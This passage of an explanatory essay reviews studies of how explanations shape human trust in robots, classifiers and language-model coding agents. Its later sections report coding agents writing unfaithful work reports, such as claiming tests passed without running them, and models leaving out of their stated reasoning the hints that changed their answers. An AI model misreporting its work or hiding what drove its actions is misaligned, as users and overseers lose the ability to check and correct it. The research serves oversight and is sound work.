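| Random highlights | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
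| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |

People without an explanation reported the most trust but were the hardest to mislead. Faithful highlights made people 6 percentage points more likely to switch to the program's answer when it was right, and 30 points more likely when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these rates mean the highlights would help only if the program was right in more than five out of six disagreements.

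The 36% figure is uncertain, though. A program this accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had few chances to be misled, and each group had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable, and want others to validate the measure. Their experiment also had no group that judged the tweets twice without any program, so some people could have switched simply because they reconsidered. This was probably rare, because people who had agreed with a correct verdict from this program switched away from it only 2% or 3% of the time.

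With the 76% accurate program, random highlights lowered reported trust to 2.2, compared with 2.6 when the highlights were faithful or absent. They also made people less willing to accept correct verdicts (19%, against 33% without highlights), but no better at resisting wrong ones (13% against 11%). Trust in the 3% accurate program was about 2 whatever the explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a program's accuracy affects trust more than its explanations do, and that a faithful explanation can't make people trust a bad program.

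They suspect that even faithful highlights lowered trust in the best program because people expected it to reason as they do. The words that influence a program statistically may not be the ones a person would choose. The explanation can then create a second mismatch with the user's expectations, or a first one if the user had agreed with the verdict.

The questionnaire item on predictability seems to have measured partly how often participants agreed with a program instead of how well they could foresee its verdicts. The 3% accurate program always gave the opposite verdict to the 97% accurate one, so the two were equally predictable. Yet participants rated the predictability of the 3% accurate program at about 2 and that of the 97% accurate program at about 3.

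### When a faulty robot explains itself

In two experiments, a research group at the University of Southern California and its partners tested explanations from a simulated scouting robot. The robot scanned each building before a person entered and reported whether the building was safe. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear led to injury or death.

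*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Ning Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) analysed the results of 140 people, who each carried out three missions of eight buildings. Some worked with a robot that was always right. Others had a robot with a faulty camera, which sometimes missed armed gunmen and gave a wrong report in 16.7% of cases. The robot gave its verdict alone, with its level of confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with what each of its sensors had detected.

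When the robot was faulty, explanations greatly improved people's decisions and mission completion. Without an explanation, people made the correct decision 71.9% of the time and completed 52.2% of their missions. Those rates were 91.9% and 97.1% with confidence figures, and 87.0% and 93.7% with sensor reports. But the explanations had no statistically significant effect on how often people followed the robot, so a tester who measured only that would have missed the improvement.

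*Is It My Looks?*, a later paper by the same group (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues), reports an experiment that gave 61 students at a military college eight missions of 15 buildings each. The robot was right about 12 of the 15. This time, adding a confidence figure significantly reduced how often people followed the robot, from 89.3% to 78.9%, while correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%. Reported trust rose from 2.99 to 5.07 on a seven-point scale even though people followed the robot less, and both changes fit their better results.

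Neither paper reports separately how often people followed the robot when it was right and when it was wrong, but these rates can be estimated. Let *F* be the share of decisions in which people followed the robot, *C* the share of correct decisions and *w* the share of wrong reports. Each decision was a choice between two options, so a correct decision meant either following a right report or rejecting a wrong one. The share of decisions in which people followed a right report is then

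(*F* + *C* − *w*) / 2,

and the rest of *F* consists of wrong reports that they followed.

| Robot and explanation | Reported trust (1 to 7) | Followed when right (estimate) | Followed when wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot in the 2016 study, verdict only | 4.31 | 78% | 57% |
| The same, with sensor reports | 6.07 | 91% | 34% |
| The same, with confidence | 6.15 | 96% | 28% |
| Robot in the later study, verdict only | 2.99 | 86% | nearly 100% |
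| The same, with confidence | 5.07 | 90% | 35% |

In both studies, the explanations seem to have reduced overreliance and underreliance, as a good explanation should. The 2016 estimates are rougher because a fatal mistake restarted the mission, which may have changed the mix of reports people saw.

The experiments only partly match the case of a surprised user, because participants couldn't see inside the buildings and so had no answer of their own for the robot to contradict. They used the explanations to judge how reliable the robot was each time. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that someone might have learned to ignore any report with a confidence below 75%. This worked because the robot's other sensors sometimes contradicted the faulty camera, which lowered its confidence when it was wrong. A delivery robot with one outdated map has no second source to lower its confidence in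 this way.

The 2016 study also shows that a test with a perfect agent can miss the effects of explanations. When the robot was always right, explanations had no significant effect on trust, missions completed or correct decisions. There were no mistakes to catch, and people already followed the robot 93.4% of the time without an explanation.

People trusted the faulty robot with confidence figures (6.15) almost as much as the perfect robot with confidence figures (6.18). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like a problem, since people were meant to learn when not to trust the faulty robot. They suggest that people trusted it because its explanations made it more useful. That is reasonable, but a score of 6.15 could equally come from someone who accepted every report. The scale measures average trust over a whole mission, so it can't show whether trust changed from one building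 to the next, as calibrated trust has to.

People's own ratings of how well they understood the robot's decisions were even less reliable. In the later experiment, confidence figures raised these ratings from 2.75 to 3.65 out of 7. But people correctly identified which of the robot's parts needed repair 27.5% of the time with the figures and 41.4% without them. The figures helped people reject a bad report but didn't help them find its cause. Wang and colleagues think that people without the figures had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

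### Comparing belief, choice and outcome

*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) combines what people believe about an agent with what they do. Its experiment is close to the four-step procedure. In each of 15 rounds, a participant looked at a picture of a meal and chose one of four calorie counts. An AI assistant then gave its own choice with an explanation. The participant ticked a box if she thought the assistant could estimate the calories better than she could, and then chose between its answer and her own. She learned the correct answer after each round. The assistant was right in 11 rounds.

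The researchers analysed the results of 160 people in four equal groups. Every group got an explanation with the source of the data, the calorie estimate and the assistant's choice. For one group it contained nothing else of importance. For the others, it also emphasised one of three principles:

- *honesty*, with details of how uncertain the assistant was
- *transparency*, with an account of how it had reached its answer
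- *fairness*, with a warning about possible bias, for instance that none of the people who had labelled a picture of an Indian curry were chefs or came from outside the West

In each round, Mehrotra and colleagues check whether the participant or the assistant was closer to the correct calorie count. They count trust as appropriate if the participant believed that the closer party was better and chose its answer. It is over-trust if she believed in the assistant and chose its answer although she was closer, and under-trust if she believed in herself and chose her own answer although the assistant was closer. When participants said that one party was better but chose the other's answer, the researchers call this inconsistency, with a good or bad outcome.

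| Share of rounds | Basic explanation | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Inconsistent, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistent, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Good outcomes in total (first two rows) | 74.5% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 77.0% |

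Fairness was the only principle that significantly increased appropriate trust (p < 0.001). Length probably doesn't explain this, because the honesty and transparency explanations were about as long.

The improvement looks much smaller in the last row, which adds up the researchers' figures. Appropriate trust rose by 13.4 percentage points, but good outcomes rose by only 2.5. The warnings about bias seem mostly to have aligned people's stated beliefs with choices that would have been good anyway. This may be useful, since a user who chooses well without knowing why might not do so again. But 2.5 points is the more relevant figure for someone who mainly cares whether users choose well.

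Inconsistency can also be reasonable. A participant who thinks the assistant is generally better at estimating calories might sensibly reject its answer when she notices that it has misidentified the dish. Some people had less thoughtful reasons. One told the researchers that he ticked the box and then chose his own answer to see what would happen, and planned to do it again if it kept his score up.

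The warnings about bias worked partly by making people trust the assistant more. One participant said that if the assistant admitted its data were biased, it was more trustworthy than his own common sense. An admission of bias is a questionable reason to accept a calorie count. Over-trust was also highest in the group that saw the warnings, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Disclosing a weakness can evidently persuade people, so a designer shouldn't assume it will make them more careful.

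The groups also set a trust meter from 0 to 100 after each round. Ratings were highest for the honesty explanations, about 8 points above those for the basic explanation (p = 0.015), while the fairness explanations made no significant difference. A designer who relied on the meter would have chosen the honesty explanations, even though the fairness ones did best on appropriate trust. Helpfulness ratings would not have helped the designer choose, since all four groups averaged between 6.3 and 6.7 out of 10. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (2022), which uses the calorie task as an example, likewise distinguishes explanations meant to produce an appropriate amount of trust from those that promote trust in the agent.

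### Trust after the agent has been wrong

Suppose the woman has found out that the robot took a pointless detour last week. She may now trust its other decisions too little, though most of them are right. Explaining the failure could correct this, but it could also lead her to trust the robot more than it deserves.

In three experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why an aid might err. Knowing this increased their trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

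The scouting robot's explanations also raised trust in an error-prone machine, but in that study people's decisions improved. Wang and colleagues think this is because the explanations had different purposes. Dzindolet's participants heard why the aid might err before they started. This information served more or less as an excuse and wasn't designed to help them work out which of the aid's answers were wrong. The scouting robot, by contrast, gave new information about each building.

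The same distinction applies to the delivery robot. "My map is sometimes out of date" helps the woman understand last week's detour but not judge tonight's. She can tell which decisions to question if the robot says, "The lock times for A are from March, and I have checked the ones for B today."

An apology without such information may achieve little. In the later scouting experiment, some versions of the robot admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. These admissions and promises had no significant overall effect on trust, on how often people followed the robot or on their decisions. When the robot gave no other explanation, trust was slightly higher with the admission (3.13) than without it (2.86). When the robot gave confidence figures, trust was about 5.1 with or without the admission. The difference between these two effects was just short of statistical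 significance (p = 0.054).

This was a weak test of the promise, because participants never saw the robot keep it. They were told that each mission used a new robot, and the update was due only after the mission ended. A person who works with the same robot for months can see whether it repeats a mistake.

In the calorie experiment, trust recovered mostly through later correct answers. In Mehrotra and colleagues' statistical model, a mistake that followed a correct answer lowered the trust meter by nearly 14 points, and a correct answer in the next round raised it by about 9. Two mistakes in a row lowered trust more than a single mistake did.

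Honesty explanations made this reaction milder. The gap in trust between a right answer and a wrong one was about 5 points smaller than with the basic explanation (p = 0.010). Mehrotra and colleagues see this as an advantage because trust recovers better, but it could also be a fault. After a run of wrong answers, the user ought to trust the agent less, and an explanation that reduces the drop in trust may keep her following it. To tell trust repair from overreliance, the tester has to continue the test after the failure and score later disagreements by who was right, as before.

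### Why the findings conflict

Explanations lowered reported trust in the most accurate tweet program, raised it in a faulty scouting robot, and made no significant difference to it in a perfect one. The experiments differed in ways that should change how explanations affect trust, so these results are less contradictory than they look.

The task determines what the user can do with an explanation. People can already judge whether a tweet is offensive, so highlighted words may add little except a reason to doubt their first answer. A sensor report on a building they haven't entered gives them information they lacked. Judging calories falls somewhere in between. In a pilot for the calorie study, people relied on the assistant more for cuisines they didn't know. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly by allowing verification, which fits this pattern only if verification includes judging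 how reliable the agent is in a particular case.

The agent's accuracy limits how much an explanation can help. There is no overreliance to reduce if the agent is always right, and people soon stop trusting an agent that is almost always wrong, whatever it tells them. Explanations can help most when the agent is often right but makes enough mistakes that users need to distinguish its correct decisions from its wrong ones. The scouting robots, which were right about 80% of the time, were in this range.

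The choice of measure can change which explanation appears best, and the two measures can move in opposite directions within one experiment. This applies to behaviour as well as to questionnaires. In the 2016 study, people followed the faulty robot somewhat more often when it gave explanations, and their decisions improved because they had started out rejecting too many correct reports. In the later study, people followed the robot less when it gave explanations, and their decisions also improved because they had started out accepting nearly all of the wrong reports.

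*Length of use* matters because people also learn from the agent's record. In the later scouting experiment, half the robots looked like dogs. People trusted these less than the ordinary-looking ones on the first mission (3.58 against 4.39), but appearance made no significant difference from the second mission on. The calorie study lasted only about 35 minutes, and the tweet study covered only 15 tweets. A household robot may explain itself for years to the same person, who could start to skip its explanations or learn which ones to doubt.

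Because of these differences, a designer shouldn't simply adopt the explanation that worked best in someone else's experiment. Published switching rates would be more useful than a single accuracy figure, because the designer could combine them with the accuracy and costs of their own agent. The result would still be only a first estimate. If the new agent is wrong more often than the one in the experiment, users will probably notice after a while and switch less readily, so the designer still has to repeat the test with people who have used the agent for some time.

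## When a language-model agent explains its own actions

When the delivery robot explains that the door on A is locked, a program has found the entry in its map that changed the route. A *language-model agent* uses a model that generates text, and it acts by writing commands for other software to carry out. It has no comparable entry to look up when the user asks why it did something. The same model writes the answer, usually in fluent and confident prose, but that answer may not report what produced the command.

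Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to put the day before the month in invoice dates. The agent changes a label in `invoice.py`, as she expected, but it also changes a line in `dates.py`, a file she didn't mention. She asks why. If the invoices get their dates from that file, the edit was necessary. But other parts of the shop's software may use it too, and the agent may have broken them.

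### Three records of the same edit

 

*From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an agent's explanation has to account for a sequence of actions, not just a final text. The developer has up to three records of those actions.

| Record | What it contains here | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log of actions and results | The agent read the project's rules, edited both files and ran the invoice tests | What the agent did, in what order, and what came back | Why it did so |
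| The reasoning written before the edit | "The rules say to change date formats in `dates.py`" | What the model had written down by the time it acted | Whether that made a difference, and what else did |
| The answer to "why?" | "I wanted to keep the dates consistent" | What the agent now gives as its reason | Whether that reason played any part |

The log is the most reliable of these because the agent doesn't write it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that the surrounding software records each command as the agent issues it, whereas the agent writes the plans and reports itself. The log can show that the agent read the rules before the edit, but not that it made the edit because of them.

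The reasoning an agent writes before acting, or *chain of thought*, comes closer to the reason for its action than an answer it gives afterwards. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so only what it writes before the action can influence that action. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that later answers are unlikely to be real introspection, because the model generates them in the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. An answer in the first person can therefore be a post-hoc rationalisation.

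A designer can also have a separate program write the explanation from the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) takes this approach and has people check the explanations against the log. This can make the account of the actions more accurate, but it can't supply reasons that the log doesn't contain.

### Comparing reports with logs

An agent's account of what it did is the easiest part of an explanation to check, and it is often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, and compared the claims in each report with the log of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 100 of those contained more than one such claim.

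Yang and colleagues call these claims unfaithful, meaning that they don't match the record of the work. A report can therefore pass their test and still give the wrong reason for an action.

They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The page that ran the search still requested 100, so the edit didn't have the promised effect.

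*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found a similar pattern. The record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A user with little time therefore has more reason to check claims of completion first.

Agents also leave most of their work out of their reports. In the 5,115 SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could analyse for omissions, the median log had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Much of this is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. It matters more when an agent claims a result without having taken the action that would have established it. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the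 test files and never run them.

An omission also matters if the missing fact would change what the user does next. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests for this by comparing the instructions that follow from a report alone with those that follow once the missing facts are restored. If the agent doesn't mention `dates.py`, the developer has no reason to ask about the export that uses it.

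Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that when an agent departs from its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan. This would make reports least reliable when the agent does something unexpected. But part of this result comes from how they measure drift. They compare how well the reported sequence of actions fits the plan with how well it fits the log. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't fit the plan better than it fits the log. A better fit to the plan is possible only when the agent departed from it, so the correlation they found (0.55) may overstate the drift.

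Since logs are long, a designer may want another model to check reports against them. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and guided it with their classification of errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they just asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to match claims with actions, but it was too lenient. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A designer should test the checker against human judgements before relying on it.

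### Planting a reason to see if the model mentions it

No log records a model's reasons, so researchers test a model's explanations by supplying a reason themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful about a factor if it mentions the factor when adding it changes the decision, and omits the factor when adding it doesn't. Citing a rule that made no difference is therefore as much a failure as omitting one that did. The paper uses this standard to reward models during training.

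Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the correct answer to each multiple-choice question in a set was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the position and instead justified whatever answer they gave.

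In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested *reasoning models*, which learn in training to write long chains of thought before they answer. They gave the models six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a previous answer, and information the models weren't supposed to have. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't a sign of openness.

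Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These figures also depend on how the reasoning is classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A user may never see the reasoning, because many products show only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

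| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The exact shares are uncertain because the search counted words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and because some models would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. But neither problem seems large enough to explain why mentions so rarely appeared in the answer alone.

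### Asking the model why

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the developer's question. They inserted a thought into a model's reasoning and let the model continue as if it had written the thought itself. For example, they asked models for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list that normally included Einstein more than 99% of the time. The inserted thought was that the model should avoid Einstein, either for a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans).

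The thoughts usually led the models to leave Einstein out. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They ran the experiment on 50 lists.

| Model | Acknowledged the plausible thought | Acknowledged the extreme thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

In the other cases, the models gave reasons unrelated to the inserted thought, for instance that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. That isn't why the model left Einstein out, although it has the form of a good contrastive explanation because it answers the question, names the foil and sounds reasonable.

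(The researchers seem to have counted follow-up questions for all 30,000 lists, including those where the model had kept the item. This would make DeepSeek-R1's figures too low, since it kept the item in 26% to 44% of cases.)

Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, partly because internal activity associated with deception was strong while the models wrote these answers. But the models may simply have given the kind of answer people usually give to such a question. Either way, the user gets a reason that didn't cause the decision. The plausible thoughts are a better guide to ordinary use, because a coding agent is more likely to act on a mistaken but sensible idea than on hatred of humans.

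### Whether chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's decision. They count an explanation as faithful only if its steps are sound, influenced the answer, and include all the relevant causes. The experiments with hints show reasoning that leaves out a cause. In other cases, the reasoning contains a mistake but the model still gives the correct answer, so it must have reached that answer in a way the text doesn't describe.

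Barez and colleagues think a language model's explanation can differ from its actual computation partly because of how these models work. A model does many calculations in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes at once, while a text can only describe one step after another. For example, researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 found that it combined remembered patterns for numbers of about that size with more exact calculation. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel routes comes from smaller models.

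They still want people to use chains of thought to communicate with models and find errors, but with further checks. One check is to change or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. If the coding agent still edits `dates.py` after someone removes the sentence about the project's rules, that sentence wasn't necessary for the edit. It may still have contributed, since the model can sometimes reach the same decision another way when the sentence is missing.

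One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases but justifies it with textbook medicine, which a doctor can verify. This argument and a similar one by Fok and Weld work for a single decision, but not for a developer who wants to change what her agent does next time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues more optimistically that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour.

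Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their experiments with three small models, the usual test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful. In many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

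When the hint was a professor's opinion, sampling the reasoning 16 times raised the chance of at least one mention of the hint to nearly 90% for one model. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include a mention about 89% of the time, but a user normally gets only one explanation. Repeated sampling made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or data.

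Their distinction is sound, but an incomplete explanation can still be unhelpful to a surprised user if it omits the cause that would have shown her the mistake. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats written reasoning as worth monitoring but not reliable enough to be the only check on what a model is doing.

### What people do with the explanations

People have to decide whether to follow a language model without knowing if its explanation is faithful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was right, and it produced arguments for the wrong answers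 as well as the right ones.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Even so, people with sources did only slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by always agreeing. They clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and some said that having links was enough to make an answer more credible.

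The rate of agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had gotten wrong in a pilot. The wrong answers to these questions probably looked more plausible than the right ones.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. An inconsistency is easy to check because both conflicting statements are on the screen. But the other nine explanations were consistent, so designers can't rely on contradictions to reveal a model's mistakes.

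A person supervising an agent has much more to check than one answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise several recent studies of how people do this. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people had trouble verifying an agent's work from a plain list of its actions. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Catalan and colleagues observed four software engineers, who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the seventeen developers they interviewed mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

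These studies are small, but they suggest that giving the developer the whole log won't be enough. An explanation has to point her to the few entries relevant to the surprising action.

### When the user objects

If the developer finds a fault in the explanation, the agent may defend an error, or it may abandon a correct answer to agree with her. Kim and colleagues note that many studies have found that language models change their answers when someone challenges them. Models also do this when someone rephrases or repeats the question. So if the agent changes its answer after an objection, that doesn't show the objection was right.

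Young's 2026 experiments give a rough measure of both tendencies, although his hints came with the question and not as objections to an answer. Each kind of hint appeared in about 6,000 runs. When a professor supposedly favoured a wrong option, the models chose it 2,037 times (about 34%), which resembles giving way to a user. When the hint presented a wrong option as a previous answer, they chose it 652 times (about 11%), which resembles defending an error. These rates overstate the hints' influence, since the models would have made some of the same mistakes anyway.

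The models were also more open about deferring to a professor than about standing by an answer they had supposedly given before. In 59% of the professor cases, both the reasoning and the answer mentioned the professor's authority. In 72% of the previous-answer cases, only the reasoning mentioned the earlier answer, so a user who read just the final answer could not tell that the earlier one had influenced it.

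Yang and colleagues studied 286 real cases in which a user challenged a coding agent's report and the agent conceded. Dealing with the problem then took an average of 4.3 more turns by the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6). Because every agent in the sample conceded, the study can't show how often agents defend their errors or give up correct claims.

In one good example of how to respond, an agent had created four files of pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that could be, the agent listed the files again, counted ten and corrected its report. The recount gave the user the right number, which neither defending the report nor simply withdrawing it would have done.

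As with users' reliance, a designer has to score the agent's responses by whether the agent or the user was right. An agent that gives way in 80% of disputes, whether or not it was right, would correct 24 of 30 errors but also abandon 56 of 70 correct answers.

### Explaining the edit to `dates.py`

Suppose the log of the developer's request looks like this:

1. The agent read the project's rules, which say to change date formats only in `dates.py`.
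2. It read `invoice.py` and saw that invoices get their dates from `dates.py`.
3. It searched for other files that use `dates.py` and found the monthly export to the shop's accountant.
4. It changed the label in `invoice.py` and the format in `dates.py`.
5. It ran the invoice tests, which passed.

When the developer asks about `dates.py`, the agent could answer, "I updated the shared date handling to keep everything consistent. The change is safe, and all the dates now work correctly." This might reassure her, but it gives her nothing to check. The log also doesn't support the claim that all the dates work, because the agent never tested the export.

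A better answer would be: "Invoices get their dates from `dates.py`, and the project's rules say to change date formats only there (steps 1 and 2). The invoice tests passed (step 5). The monthly export also uses this file (step 3), but I haven't tested the export. Its test compares a new export with a saved one, so the test will fail if the order of the dates has changed."

This answer helps her whether or not the edit was right. If she didn't know about the rule and the export test passes, she has good reason to accept the edit. If the test fails, she knows the agent has changed the accountant's file, and she can ask for a separate format for invoices. If she dropped the rule last month, she can see the agent is following an outdated instruction and delete that instruction.

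The test has to be able to reveal the problem. Running the invoice tests again would only confirm what the agent already knew. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plug-in with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

The software should also attach the log entries itself, because an agent can cite a real entry that doesn't support its claim. Another agent in the same study reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the healthy result came from an older version. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the display mark any claimed result that no logged action verified. Here, it would mark "all the dates now work correctly".

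Even the better answer doesn't prove that the agent edited `dates.py` because of the rule. To find out, the developer could undo the edit and repeat the request several times with the rule and several times without it. If the agent edits the file in nine of ten runs with the rule and two of ten without it, the rule probably made the difference. If it edits the file in nine of ten runs either way, deleting the rule won't stop it. Few people would do this for a single edit, but it would be worthwhile for a designer whose agent keeps giving the same reason.
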